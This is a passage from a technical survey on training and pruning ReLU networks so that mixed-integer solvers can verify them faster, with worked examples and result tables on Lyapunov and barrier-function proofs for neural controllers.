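where $b_j$ is the neuron's constant, $W_{jk}$ is its weight on neuron $k$ of the previous layer, and $h_k$ is that neuron's output in the relaxed solution. Subtracting the ordinary gradient of $f$ gives the gradient of the gap. The formula requires the linear program to have a unique, non-degenerate solution. Each program takes only milliseconds to solve, but training needs at least one per batch.

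### Why the width and gap penalties go together

These derivatives treat $l$ and $u$ as constants, although both change with the weights. In the example, $\nu = u/(u-l) = 0.917$ and the true output has slope 1, so the computed derivative of the gap with respect to the neuron's constant is −0.083. The gap at the centre is $(\hat r - \hat m)/2$, so the full derivative, which includes the change in the bounds, is −0.5. The gap penalty therefore omits five sixths of the full derivative. It also omits the entire derivative with respect to the weights, because they affect the gap at the centre only through the bounds.

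Tsay adds the width penalty to make up for this. The full gradient includes the gap's sensitivity to each bound. Adding $\alpha$ times the width penalty replaces these sensitivities with $\alpha$ for every $u$ and $-\alpha$ for every $l$. For the example neuron, the true sensitivities are 0.042 for $u$ and −0.458 for $l$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the combination gives exactly the right derivative with respect to the weights. But changing the neuron's constant moves both bounds equally, so the width penalty adds nothing to the derivative with respect to the constant. The distance penalty would supply most of the missing part, since it acts on the bound nearer zero. Tsay did not report results for the distance and gap penalties together.

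Another, more practical reason to combine the penalties is that a width penalty can make neurons stable, which removes binary variables, while a gap penalty mainly tightens the relaxation of the neurons that stay unstable.

### Results on surrogate models

Tsay tested the three penalties on the same functions as RS loss, using networks with 25 neurons per hidden layer and 100,000 to 150,000 samples for the two-input functions. Gurobi again searched for each network's lowest output, with a limit of 1,800 seconds. The table shows the average number of unstable neurons and the solve time for networks with three hidden layers, or 75 ReLUs. Each penalty has a weight of 0.001, including both penalties in the combination.

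| Penalty | Himmelblau | Peaks | Ackley, two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0; 244 s | 74.9; 117 s | 75.0; 463 s |
| Width | 32.7; 0.07 s | 43.1; 0.08 s | 38.8; 0.25 s |
| Distance | 34.9; 0.15 s | 44.0; 0.10 s | 51.8; 0.87 s |
| Gap | 75.0; 0.98 s | 75.0; 0.13 s | 75.0; 0.35 s |
| Width and gap | 28.6; 0.05 s | 41.1; 0.03 s | 33.2; 0.02 s |

The width penalty made the Himmelblau network about 3,500 times faster to solve. With five hidden layers, the differences between the penalties are larger:

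| Penalty | Himmelblau | Peaks | Ackley, two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.0; over 1,800 s | 124.9; over 1,800 s | 125.0; over 1,800 s |
| Width | 51.2; 0.23 s | 64.7; 0.17 s | 66.5; 2.5 s |
| Distance | 53.7; 0.74 s | 67.4; 0.57 s | 83.3; 36 s |
| Gap | 125.0; 33 s | 124.8; 124 s | 125.0; 74 s |
| Width and gap | 46.4; 0.05 s | 59.4; 0.12 s | 64.2; 0.20 s |

The largest networks had five layers of 50 neurons and approximated the Ackley function with five inputs. Without a penalty, Gurobi could not solve them within the time limit. At a weight of 0.0001, combining the penalties reduced the time to 0.52 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for bound width alone, 21 for relaxation gap alone and 26 for distance to stability alone.

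### The cost in accuracy and training time

The next table gives the mean squared error on test data, divided by the error of the unpenalized network and averaged over the three functions with two inputs.

| Penalty | 3 layers, weight 0.0001 | 3 layers, 0.001 | 3 layers, 0.01 | 5 layers, 0.0001 | 5 layers, 0.001 | 5 layers, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.40 | 0.99 | 4.8 | 0.78 | 1.75 | 11 |
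| Distance | 0.61 | 0.68 | 3.1 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 6.5 |
| Gap | 0.65 | 1.02 | 7.2 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 33 |
| Width and gap | 0.47 | 1.87 | 12 | 0.89 | 3.75 | 43 |

At the lightest weight, every penalty reduced the error, probably by limiting overfitting. At a weight of 0.001, the width and distance penalties did not increase the error on average with three layers, but they did with five. At 0.01, all the errors rose sharply.

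A larger test error does not always lead to a worse answer, so Tsay also compared the lowest points the solver found. He counted an answer as worse if it was at least 5% higher than the answer without a penalty. On the Himmelblau function, a light width penalty did not make the answer worse. But answers on the simpler functions were sensitive to the penalty weight, and some of the fastest solves came from networks that gave worse answers.

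This problem is most obvious in Tsay's facility study, where a network takes as input which of 50 possible facilities to open and predicts the distribution of costs. With five layers, the unpenalized network took 702 seconds to solve. A width penalty at weight 0.01 cut this to 0.19 seconds and lowered the prediction loss from 3.06 to 2.86. The combination at the same weight took only 0.06 seconds, but its loss was 23, so the network no longer made useful predictions. At 0.001, the combination took 0.39 seconds with a loss of 2.91. A width penalty weight of 0.01 was harmless here but multiplied the error on the test functions by 5 to 11, so a designer has to tune the weight again for each task.

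Networks trained to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions have some protection against this kind of failure. If a penalty leaves the controller unable to stabilize the machine, or flattens the Lyapunov function, the verifier finds a counterexample, so nobody mistakes a fast solve for a success, as they could with a surrogate model. But a controller can pass the check and still perform poorly.

At weight 0.001, the width penalty made training take 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as unpenalized training, the distance penalty 1.6 to 1.9 times, the gap penalty 4.6 to 9.7 times and the combination 4.4 to 7.3 times. With three layers, unpenalized training took 84 seconds on average. The width penalty added about 41 seconds, much less than the 244 seconds it saved on a single solve for the Himmelblau function. The gap penalty added about 450 seconds, so on that function it would save time overall only if the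 solver had to run at least twice.

### Fewer binary variables do not always mean a faster solve

The gap penalty left all 75 neurons of the Himmelblau network unstable, yet it cut the solve time from 244 seconds to about one second. RS loss at its heaviest weight left 72.5 neurons unstable, and solving took 284 seconds. The network trained with the gap penalty was therefore much faster to solve, even though it had slightly more binary variables.

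In the five-layer Ackley networks at weight 0.0001, the width penalty left 99.3 unstable neurons and the combination left 99.8, but solving took 470 seconds with the width penalty and 2.5 seconds with the combination. The main measured difference was the relaxation gap, 8.54 for the width penalty and almost zero for the combination.

A small gap is not enough for fast solving either. On the five-layer Himmelblau networks, the gap penalty at weight 0.0001 reduced the gap from 351 to 0.01, but all 125 neurons stayed unstable and solving took 582 seconds. The combination left 77 unstable and took 0.6 seconds. Even with a good bound, the solver has to find an on/off pattern that reaches it, which is harder with more binary variables.

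The number of linear pieces is no better at predicting solve time. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, trained five-layer networks on the Peaks function with and without a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalized networks had more pieces on average (8,560 against 6,717) but took 10 seconds to solve instead of 147.

Plate and colleagues also found that tighter bounds can save much of the solve time without changing the network. For the unpenalized networks, computing tighter bounds with linear programs took 1.2 seconds and reduced the solve time from 147 to 49 seconds. Some of this gain may come from neurons that the tighter bounds proved stable. Tsay used interval bounds, so Tsay's reported speedups would probably be smaller against a baseline with tighter bounds.

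### What the gap penalty does to the function

Apart from any effect on binary variables, a heavy gap penalty can reduce accuracy by pulling the network towards a convex function. All the constraints in an LP relaxation are linear, so the average of two allowed solutions is also allowed. In a minimization problem, this makes the lowest allowed output a convex function of the input. The gap can therefore be zero at every input only if the network is convex. The Himmelblau function is not convex, since it has four separate minima. This may explain why the errors grew so much at weight 0.01, though Tsay did not test it.

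The solver only needs the relaxation's lowest value over the whole box to match the network's lowest value, which is possible even if the network is not convex. The gap doesn't have to be zero everywhere, so the penalty is stricter than necessary.

### Stabilizing neurons after training

Plate and colleagues propose a method for trained networks. It samples many inputs and finds neurons that are active, or inactive, for at least 90% of them. It then shifts each such neuron's bias just enough to make it always active, or always inactive, on the samples, if the shift is at most 30% of the neuron's observed range. To limit the error, it also adjusts the next layer's biases to compensate for the average change in the neuron's output. Another step merges neurons that behave almost identically.

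The example neuron qualifies because it is on in about 98% of the box and needs a change of only 0.5 in a range of 6. The method would raise its constant to 3 and subtract about 0.497 times the outgoing weight from the constant of each neuron that receives its output. Before that weight is applied, the remaining error is about 0.003 wherever the neuron was already on, but it reaches 0.497 in the corner where the neuron used to be off. In a controller, the switch might matter most in such rare states.

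The method worked well on networks that model biomass gasification, which have seven inputs and eight layers of 30 neurons. Gurobi could not solve any of the five original networks within two hours. After the changes, it solved all five in an average of 154 seconds, including the time to modify the network, or 53 seconds with the tighter bounds. The mean absolute error doubled, from 0.0011 to 0.0022. On the Peaks networks, the solve time fell by less, from 147 to 49 seconds, which was no better than with tighter bounds alone. The error also rose more, from 0.023 to 0.101.

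This procedure would need one change for a Lyapunov proof, because it could leave some states unchecked. Plate and colleagues choose the new constants from samples, then fix the binary variables of the neurons that now seem always on. If such a neuron can still be off at some unsampled state, fixing its variable at 1 forces its input to be non-negative. This excludes the state from the program, so it would go unchecked without any warning. Replacing the ReLUs of these neurons with the identity in both the program and the deployed network avoids this, because the verifier then checks the network that will run.

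### How far the results carry over to a Lyapunov check

Tsay's networks have 50 to 250 ReLUs, which is comparable to the 52 to 148 binary variables in the decrease programs of Dai and colleagues if no neuron is stable. But many of Tsay's networks were larger than their functions required, so training could make half the neurons stable with little loss of performance. The pendulum controller of Dai and colleagues has only four neurons, so the Lyapunov network is the better target.

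Unlike a Lyapunov function, a surrogate model also has training data that fix the scale of its output. Multiplying $V$ by 0.01 divides the relaxation gap by 100 and can reduce the widths and distances too, but it leaves the Lyapunov conditions unchanged and the proof no easier. The loss therefore has to fix the scale another way. Ledesma Martin and Pauli penalize any sampled state where $V$ does not fall by at least a chosen margin. A positive margin would stop training from lowering the penalties by shrinking $V$.

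Data doesn't fix the controller's output range either. In the pendulum example with angle and angular velocity between −1 and 1, halving the torque range from ±6 to ±3 newton-metres would reduce the largest next angular velocity from about 9.7 to about 5.7. This would also reduce the bound widths throughout the next-state copy of the Lyapunov network, so a width penalty on that copy pushes training toward controllers that use less torque. Using less torque makes the proof easier but could shrink the region of attraction, since the pendulum may need the full torque to recover from a large tilt.

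The penalties also have to cover both copies of each Lyapunov neuron. The neuron with input $2x_1 - x_2 + 3.2$ was stable in the present-state copy but had bounds of −0.1 and 6.5 in the next-state copy. Its distance penalty there is 0.1, so training raises the constant to 3.3 and removes the one binary variable the neuron still needed. A penalty computed only on the present-state copy would leave the neuron unchanged.

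### Why one relaxation cannot prove the decrease

Many of Tsay's penalized networks needed only one relaxation and no branching, but no penalty can achieve this for a decrease program whose verified region surrounds the goal. This is the biggest difference from Tsay's setting.

For example, suppose a point moves by $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t$ on the square $[-1, 1]^2$, with $V(x) = |x_1| + |x_2|$. From either of the corners $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the next state has $V = 1.8$. The relaxation also allows the average of these two solutions, in which the present state is the goal but the next-state copy of $V$ still outputs 1.8. The two copies are linked only through $x_t$, so the present-state copy can output its true value at the goal, 0. The relaxation therefore allows a violation of at least 1.8, although the true maximum is 0.

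The same argument applies to any controller and any Lyapunov function, as long as the region contains two opposite states, at least one of which does not reach the goal in a single step. The solver must then branch or add cutting planes, however well the networks are trained. A gap penalty computed over the whole region also conflicts with the Lyapunov conditions. Closing the gap everywhere would require the next-state value of $V$ to be a concave function of the present state, but a concave function cannot have its lowest value at the goal and rise around it.

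Splitting the region at the goal removes this obstacle. In the quarter of the square where both coordinates are positive or zero, $V$ falls by exactly $0.1(x_1 + x_2)$, and no expression inside an absolute value changes sign. This makes the relaxation exact, so four small programs prove the decrease without branching. As with RS loss, the designer could therefore compute the penalties separately on each cell.

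The penalty would also have to be stricter near the goal. In this example, a remaining gap of 0.01 prevents a proof wherever $|x_1| + |x_2|$ is below 0.1. Tsay's average weights all training points equally. Dividing each gap by the drop in $V$ at that point would give more weight to states near the goal, but a small neighbourhood of the goal would have to be excluded to keep the ratio finite. Neither change appears to have been tested.

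When people optimize over a surrogate model, they can often accept a good solution without proof that it is the best. *DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) uses a local search that needs no binary variables for the ReLUs. In one application, the search reached the best solution about five times faster than Gurobi did with an exact encoding. In a Lyapunov check, such a search could find counterexamples quickly, but it could not prove that none exist.

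The penalties could be tested on LSNC-ReLU, a public benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). It combines a controller, a Lyapunov function $V$ and a ReLU network that approximates the dynamics of a 2D quadrotor. Its tests cover rings of states where $V$ lies between two positive values, so they exclude the goal. Retraining these networks with each penalty and comparing solve times would show how much each penalty speeds up verification away from the goal, where the penalties are most likely to help.

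## Pruning weights and neurons

Pruning removes parts of the network instead of training neurons to be more stable. Setting a weight to zero removes a term from one constraint and narrows the neuron's bounds, but the neuron's binary variable disappears only if the new bounds no longer straddle zero. Removing a neuron deletes its binary variable and all its weights. Replacing a ReLU with the identity also deletes the binary variable, but keeps the neuron as a linear function.

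Any of the three changes makes the binary variable unnecessary for the example neuron, which has input $2x_1 - x_2 + 2.5$ and bounds of −0.5 and 5.5, but the changes alter the neuron's output by different amounts.

| Change | Output afterwards | Largest change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the weight on $x_2$ | $2x_1 + 2.5$, with bounds 0.5 and 4.5 | 1 |
| Remove the neuron and add the best constant to the next layer | 2.75 | 2.75 |
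| Replace the ReLU with the identity | $2x_1 - x_2 + 2.5$ | 0.5 |

Replacing the ReLU with the identity does the least damage here because the neuron is on in almost the whole box. If the neuron were almost always off, removing it would do the least damage.

Zeroing the weight worked only because the neuron was close to stable. If its constant were 1 instead of 2.5, the bounds would shrink from −2 and 4 to −1 and 3, and the neuron would still need its binary variable. Zeroing a weight can also make a stable neuron unstable. Suppose a neuron in a deeper layer has input $h_1 - 2h_2 + 1.5$, where $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. Its bounds are 0.5 and 4.5, so it is always on. Without the $h_1$ term, they become −0.5 and 1.5. A stable neuron can become unstable this way only if the range of the dropped input excludes zero, for example when that input comes from a neuron whose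 output stays above zero.

### How the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties act

Weight sparsity, the share of weights that are exactly zero, usually comes from a penalty during training. The $\ell_1$ penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and constants, and the $\ell_2$ penalty is the sum of their squares. The $\ell_1$ penalty pulls every parameter towards zero with the same force, so small weights reach zero. The $\ell_2$ penalty pulls less strongly as a weight shrinks, so weights become small but rarely reach zero.

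The two penalties also affect stability differently. If $\ell_1$ moves each parameter of the example neuron 0.5 closer to zero, the neuron's input becomes $1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 2$, with bounds 0 and 4, and the neuron is stable. The $\ell_2$ penalty shrinks all the parameters by the same factor. Halving them gives bounds of −0.25 and 2.75, and shrinking them further would never make the neuron stable. In deeper layers, $\ell_2$ can still make neurons stable because the inputs from earlier layers shrink too, so the neuron's constant starts to outweigh the weighted inputs.

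In the first layer, the $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights narrows the bounds much as Tsay's width penalty does. In later layers, the $\ell_1$ penalty does not depend on how wide the incoming ranges are.

### Sparse image classifiers

Before adding RS loss, Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of sparsity alone on MNIST classifiers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They started with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it. They then added an $\ell_1$ penalty, small-weight pruning (which zeroes the weights that remain near zero), and finally ReLU pruning (which removes ReLUs). Each row of the table includes the methods above it.

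| Training | Images proved robust | Average solve time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 19.00% | 2,970 s | 99.17% |
| + $\ell_1$ penalty | 82.17% | 22.0 s | 99.00% |
| + small-weight pruning | 89.13% | 11.7 s | 98.99% |
| + ReLU pruning | 91.58% | 6.4 s | 98.94% |

The top row is not directly comparable with the others because it covers only 100 images with a limit of one hour each, while the other rows cover 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds each. If most of the images left unproved in the $\ell_1$ row ran out of time, they account for nearly all of the 22-second average, and a one-hour limit could have raised that average to around 600 seconds. The $\ell_1$ penalty therefore made solving between 5 and 135 times faster. Even a fivefold speedup is a large gain for a loss of 0.17 points of accuracy, and the later steps halved the time twice more with almost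 no further loss of accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to sparsity. Constraints with fewer terms make each linear program in the solver's tree faster to solve. But the $\ell_1$ penalty also narrows the bounds, which stabilizes neurons and tightens the relaxation. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

### Sparse surrogate models

The same penalties look much worse in Tsay's 2026 experiments on surrogate models. The table covers the networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Gurobi could not solve the unpenalized versions of these within 1,800 seconds. The error ratio is again relative to the unpenalized network and averaged over the three functions.

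| Penalty and its weight | Error ratio | Himmelblau | Peaks | Ackley, two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$, 0.0001 | 33 | 2.0 s | 91 s | 1,304 s |
| $\ell_1$, 0.01 | 1,493 | over 1,800 s | 613 s | 648 s |
| $\ell_2$, 0.0001 | 12 | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 1,721 s |
| $\ell_2$, 0.01 | 761 | 1,650 s | 1,342 s | 1,443 s |
| Width, 0.0001 | 0.78 | 1.7 s | 2.1 s | 470 s |

Both penalties made solving faster, but they multiplied the error by at least 12. On the Himmelblau function, only the lightest $\ell_2$ penalty did not worsen the solver's answer. Heavier penalties did not reliably speed up solving further. At a weight of 0.01, almost all 125 neurons of the Himmelblau networks were unstable again, probably because the penalties had shrunk the constants along with the weights. A neuron whose constant is near zero tends to have bounds on both sides of zero, even when the bounds are narrow.

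The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties in this comparison are stronger than they look, because Tsay sums them over all parameters but averages the width penalty over the neurons. These networks have 2,701 parameters, so a coefficient of 0.0001 on the sum equals 0.27 on the average over parameters. Lighter $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties might have kept the error down, but Tsay did not try any.

On the facility problem, where the penalties did less damage, an $\ell_1$ penalty with a weight of 0.0001 cut the solve time of the five-layer network from 702 to 0.61 seconds and lowered the prediction loss from 3.06 to 2.87. Since 104 of the 125 neurons were still unstable, most of the speedup must have come from the tighter relaxation, whose gap fell by a factor of more than 300. For three-layer networks of equal accuracy, the width penalty still made solving about five times faster than the $\ell_1$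 penalty did, at 0.10 seconds against 0.54, and left a third as many neurons unstable. At a weight of 0.01, the $\ell_1$ penalty gave solve times of 0.03 seconds on the smaller networks, but only because their output had become nearly constant.

The $\ell_1$ penalty reduced accuracy very little for Xiao and colleagues. One likely reason is that a classifier only needs the right output to be the largest, so shrinking all its outputs together doesn't change its prediction. A controller is more like a surrogate model, which has to get the values right, since a pendulum falls if shrinking makes the controller's gain too small.

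### Pruning neurons or pruning weights

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compared weight pruning with neuron pruning on fully connected classifiers for MNIST and for Fashion MNIST, a similar set of images of clothing. To prune weights, they trained a network, set a chosen share of its weights to zero, smallest first, and retrained it. To prune neurons, they used batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's input by a learned factor. They added an $\ell_1$ penalty that drives some of these factors towards zero, then removed the neurons with the smallest factors. After retraining, they folded the rescaling into the ordinary weights, so the verifier receives a plain ReLU network.

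They tried three verifiers. MIPVerify translates the whole problem into a mixed-integer program, Marabou uses a logic-based solver, and ERAN combines approximate bounds with mixed-integer programming. Without pruning, the tools mostly could not complete exact verification of a network with 896 neurons and about 50,000 connections within ten minutes. Neuron pruning helped all three tools, and with some settings they could verify every test network within the time limit. Weight pruning helped only on small networks and only when it removed around 90% of the weights. It helped ERAN more than MIPVerify or Marabou.

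This makes sense because the smallest weights add little to the width of a first-layer neuron's bounds. If the absolute values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, zeroing the smallest half of the weights removes only a quarter of the width, while zeroing the smallest 90% removes 81%. Weight pruning probably helped Xiao and colleagues more because their $\ell_1$ penalty had shrunk the weights during training.

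These results suggest that removing neurons would help a Lyapunov check, especially neurons in the Lyapunov network, where each removal can save two binary variables. The evidence is indirect, though, because a controller with four or ten neurons can lose far fewer than a classifier with 896.

### Replacing ReLUs with the identity

Removing a neuron discards both its linear part and its bend, although only the bend requires a binary variable. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics*, therefore used training to determine whether each neuron should remain a ReLU, become the identity or output zero. They applied this to networks that predict how a robot's surroundings respond to its actions. Their controller, which is not itself a neural network, plans each action by solving a mixed-integer program over this dynamics network, so each ReLU adds a binary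 variable, as it does in a Lyapunov check.

The choice among three functions is discrete, and gradient descent cannot make discrete choices. Liu and colleagues get around this by giving each neuron three probabilities, $p_1$ for ReLU, $p_2$ for identity and $p_3$ for zero, and by using the Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth imitation of drawing one option at random. It computes

$$z_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_k + g_k)/T\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{3} \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/T\big)}, \qquad g_k = -\log(-\log v_k),$$

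where each $v_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The neuron with input $y$ then outputs

$$z_1\,\text{ReLU}(y) + z_2\,y.$$

With $z = (0.2,\ 0.7,\ 0.1)$, an input of 2 gives 1.8 and an input of −0.5 gives −0.35. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, one of the three numbers in $z$ approaches 1 and the other two approach 0, so the blend becomes a choice of a single option. Because the blend is smooth, gradient descent can adjust the probabilities together with the weights. A penalty on the sum of all the $p_1$ discourages ReLUs.

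Training starts with a large network and reduces the number of ReLUs in stages. At each stage, the method ranks the neurons by the larger of $p_2$ and $p_3$ and fixes the highest-ranked ones as identity or zero, whichever is more probable. It leaves a set number undecided, then retrains the network so that it can adapt. Each stage leaves fewer neurons undecided than the last and produces a usable network, so the designer can compare networks of different sizes.

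Liu and colleagues tested their method on a known function of two inputs with four linear pieces. They started with a network of 576 ReLUs and pruned it in seven stages, which went from 25 ReLUs down to 2. The final network matched the function almost exactly, including the borders between the pieces. Two ReLUs are the minimum, since one makes only two pieces. Channel pruning, which can only remove neurons, left visible errors with the same number of ReLUs.

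The robot tasks were harder. For pushing a T-shaped object to a target pose, Liu and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 256 neurons on 50,000 simulated pushes. They then tested versions with 36, 24, 18 and 15 ReLUs in closed loop, the smallest having 2% of the original 768. At every size, the reduced network controlled the object better than a channel-pruned network. The full networks had 768 ReLUs for pushing and for shaping a rope, and 512 for sorting objects. Over 100 trials per task, the spread of long-term prediction errors for the reduced networks overlapped heavily with that of the full networks.

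Closed-loop performance was best with an intermediate number of ReLUs. The solver could not find good plans in time when there were too many, and predictions were too poor when there were too few. At the best size, the controller outperformed two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and SAC, when all three had the same amount of interaction with each task.

A Lyapunov proof would benefit less from this trade. A planning controller observes the outcome of every action and can correct for a bad prediction at the next step, but a proof about an inaccurate dynamics network does not apply to the machine. A proof also needs bounds $l$ and $u$ that hold at every state in the verified region. Liu and colleagues take theirs from the values that occur when they run their data through the network, which is adequate for planning but not for a proof.

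The method might still help where the dynamics network is the weak point, as it was for Dai and colleagues' 3D quadrotor, whose dynamics network had 20 ReLUs. A large network reduced to 20 ReLUs, with many more neurons kept as identities, could plausibly fit the data better with the same number of binary variables. This is untested, as is using the method on a controller or a Lyapunov function.

### Pruning a controller that already has a proof

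A Lyapunov proof applies to only one set of weights. If an engineer later prunes the controller, for example to fit it on a small onboard computer, the proof no longer applies, even if the two controllers behave alike in simulation. For the pruned controller, the proof is most likely to fail near the goal.

Suppose pruning changes the command by at most $\delta$ for the point that moves by $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,\pi(x_t)$ with $\pi(x) = -x$. If the point is now $|x_t|$ from the goal, its next state is at most $0.9\,|x_t| + 0.1\,\delta$ away. This bound is less than $|x_t|$ only while $|x_t|$ is greater than $\delta$. The point still reaches the neighbourhood of the goal but may never settle at the goal.

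The simplest option after pruning is to run the Lyapunov check again. It gives an exact answer, and the pruned network should be easier to verify than the original. If the check fails, the pruned controller may still be stable, because another Lyapunov function might work. The counterexample can be used in another round of joint training. The alternatives are worth considering only when a full check takes hours or days.

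#### Bounding the change in the command

Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, derives a limit on $\delta$ without any solver. If pruning changes the weights of layer $k$ from $W_k$ to $W_k + \delta W_k$, the command at state $x$ changes by at most

$$\|\delta W_k\| \left( \|x\| \prod_{j \ne k} \|W_j\| + \sum_{i<k} \|b_i\| \prod_{j>i,\ j \ne k} \|W_j\| \right),$$

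where $b_i$ holds the constants of layer $i$, and the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. If pruning affects several layers, their bounds add up. The title refers to pruning methods that use second derivatives to estimate how much each weight matters, but the inequality holds however the engineer chose the weights.

For a controller with only the example neuron and an output weight of 1, dropping the weight on $x_2$ gives a bound of $\|x\|$ on the change in output. This bound reaches 1.41 at the corners of the box, but the true change is at most 1. The bound is looser for deep networks because the layers' norms multiply. If three other layers can each stretch their input by a factor of 3, the bound grows 27-fold, although the layers may never all stretch the same vector that much.

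If the first layer is pruned, the sum in the formula is empty, so the bound is proportional to the distance from the goal and is zero at the goal. In the moving-point example, the point still converges to the goal if the factor in front of $\|x\|$ is below 1. The bound does not guarantee convergence if a later layer is pruned, because the constants of earlier layers keep it above zero everywhere.

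Shamrai gives no experiments and bounds only the command at a single state, not the trajectory. To turn the bound into a stability proof, the designer also needs to know how large a command error the original proof can tolerate, as in the imitation proofs of Schwan and colleagues.

#### Reducing only the verifier's copy

Another approach leaves the deployed controller unchanged and simplifies only the network that the verifier analyses. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, look for neurons whose outputs barely vary over the given set of inputs. They remove these neurons and add the range of their possible contributions to the constants of the next layer, which become intervals. If a removed neuron has outputs between 0 and 0.02 and an outgoing weight of 3, the interval added to the next neuron's constant is 0 to 0.06. The reduced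 network's possible outputs include every output the original can produce, so any property proved for the reduced network also holds for the original.

In a mixed-integer program, such an interval adds one bounded continuous variable. The method can therefore remove an unstable neuron's binary variable without changing the controller, provided the neuron's output stays small. It would not help with the example neuron, whose output ranges from 0 to 5.5.

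Ladner and Althoff tested the method with a verifier that propagates sets of states through the network, so their timings do not show how much the method would speed up a mixed-integer solver. On ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, the reduced network kept 61% of the neurons, and the time to verify one property fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. In a closed-loop test with a quadrotor, they built a reduced controller for the states near the target altitude. The verifier could use it for 60% of the remaining steps and went back to the full network for the others.

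The savings depend on the size of the input set. In an MNIST classifier with six layers of 200 ReLUs, about 29% of the neurons remained at a perturbation size of 0.001, but 56% remained at 0.005. A verified region is usually much wider, so fewer neurons will have nearly constant outputs. The added intervals also stay the same width near the goal, where even a small uncertainty outweighs the drop in $V$. The method therefore suits the outer parts of a verified region better than the centre.

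#### Reusing the old proof

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) starts instead from the search that verified the original network. Each branch that the solver closed contains a combination of on/off neuron settings that contradicts the constraints. The method reduces each combination to the settings needed for the contradiction. For example, if two neurons being off already rules out a violation, the state of a third is irrelevant. To verify the pruned network, the solver first tests these shorter combinations. It can skip every branch containing a combination that still leads to a contradiction, and it searches again only where the contradiction no longer holds. The result is a complete proof for the pruned network.

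Li and Li trained eight small MNIST classifiers, removed 20% of their connections and verified each on four images. Reuse made verification 9.2 times faster on average, but three cases became much slower. At least 80% of the old combinations still held in about 47% of cases, and fewer than 20% held in about 17%. Rounding the weights, which they tested on ACAS Xu, disturbed the proofs far less than pruning. At least 95% of the combinations held in 94% of the rounding cases, and the average speedup was 14.1. The speedups are relative to a basic solver that Li and Li built, and they acknowledge that its overall speed may not be satisfactory.

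Joint training could use the same idea from one round to the next, though Li and Li did not try this. Contradictions found in an earlier round might close many branches in a later one, at least near the end of training, when the weights change little.

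## Reducing the number of linear pieces along a safety boundary

Some exact verifiers list a network's linear pieces and check them one at a time instead of solving a mixed-integer program, so their run time depends on the number of pieces rather than the number of unstable ReLUs. The networks in *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) are barrier functions, not Lyapunov functions, so only the pieces along the safety boundary need to be checked. *SEEV* uses a training penalty that reduces the number of these pieces, in one case by 90%.

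### Barrier functions

A barrier function $b$ certifies that a system never leaves a safe set. Its main condition applies only on the boundary, where $b(x) = 0$, and requires that the system not move from there to states where $b$ is negative.

Every state with $b(x) \ge 0$ must also be safe. In continuous time, a system that starts in one of these states can leave them only by crossing the boundary, so it is enough to check the motion there. Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier function does not prove that the system reaches a goal.

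Zhang and colleagues consider dynamics of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command. On each linear piece, $b$ has a constant gradient $w$. The condition is that for every boundary state in the piece, some allowed command satisfies

$$w^\top\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge 0.$$

For example, suppose a point moves by $\dot x = -x$ and $b(x) = 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|$. The boundary is a diamond, and each of its four sides lies in a different piece. On the side where both coordinates are positive, $w = (-1, -1)$ and $w^\top(-x) = x_1 + x_2 = 1$, so $b$ rises and the point moves inwards. The same is true on the other three sides. This method needs a separate check at the corners, where pieces meet.

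A safety boundary usually crosses only a small share of a network's linear pieces. A network with two inputs and one layer of 32 ReLU neurons can have up to 529 pieces. Each neuron switches on or off along a line, and a closed convex boundary crosses each of these 32 lines at most twice, so it passes through at most 64 pieces.

To find these pieces, the verifier first searches along a line between a safe and an unsafe state until it reaches the boundary. It then flips one neuron at a time and solves a small linear program to see whether the boundary continues into the neighbouring piece. A network with 32 neurons can need 32 linear programs per piece before the verifier checks the safety conditions on that piece.

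### Penalizing differences between nearby boundary states

The number of pieces has no useful gradient, so the penalty compares the on/off patterns of training states instead. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Select the training states near the boundary, meaning those with $|b(x)| \le \epsilon$. The experiments use $\epsilon = 1$.
2. Group these states into clusters. The experiments use five.
3. Replace each neuron's on/off state with the sigmoid $\sigma_k(y) = 1/(1 + e^{-ky})$, where $y$ is the neuron's input. This is close to 1 when the neuron is clearly on and close to 0 when it is clearly off.
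4. Penalize the differences between all pairs of states in the same cluster.

If $\phi(x)$ lists the sigmoid values of all the neurons at state $x$, and $T_1, \dots, T_C$ are the clusters, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{|T_c|^2} \sum_{x,\,x' \in T_c} \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|^2.$$

Suppose a neuron has inputs of 0.5 and −0.5 at two states in a cluster. With $k = 4$, the value used in the main experiments, the sigmoid gives 0.88 and 0.12, so this pair contributes 0.58. Raising the neuron's constant by 1 changes the inputs to 1.5 and 0.5, so the neuron is on at both states and the contribution falls to 0.014.

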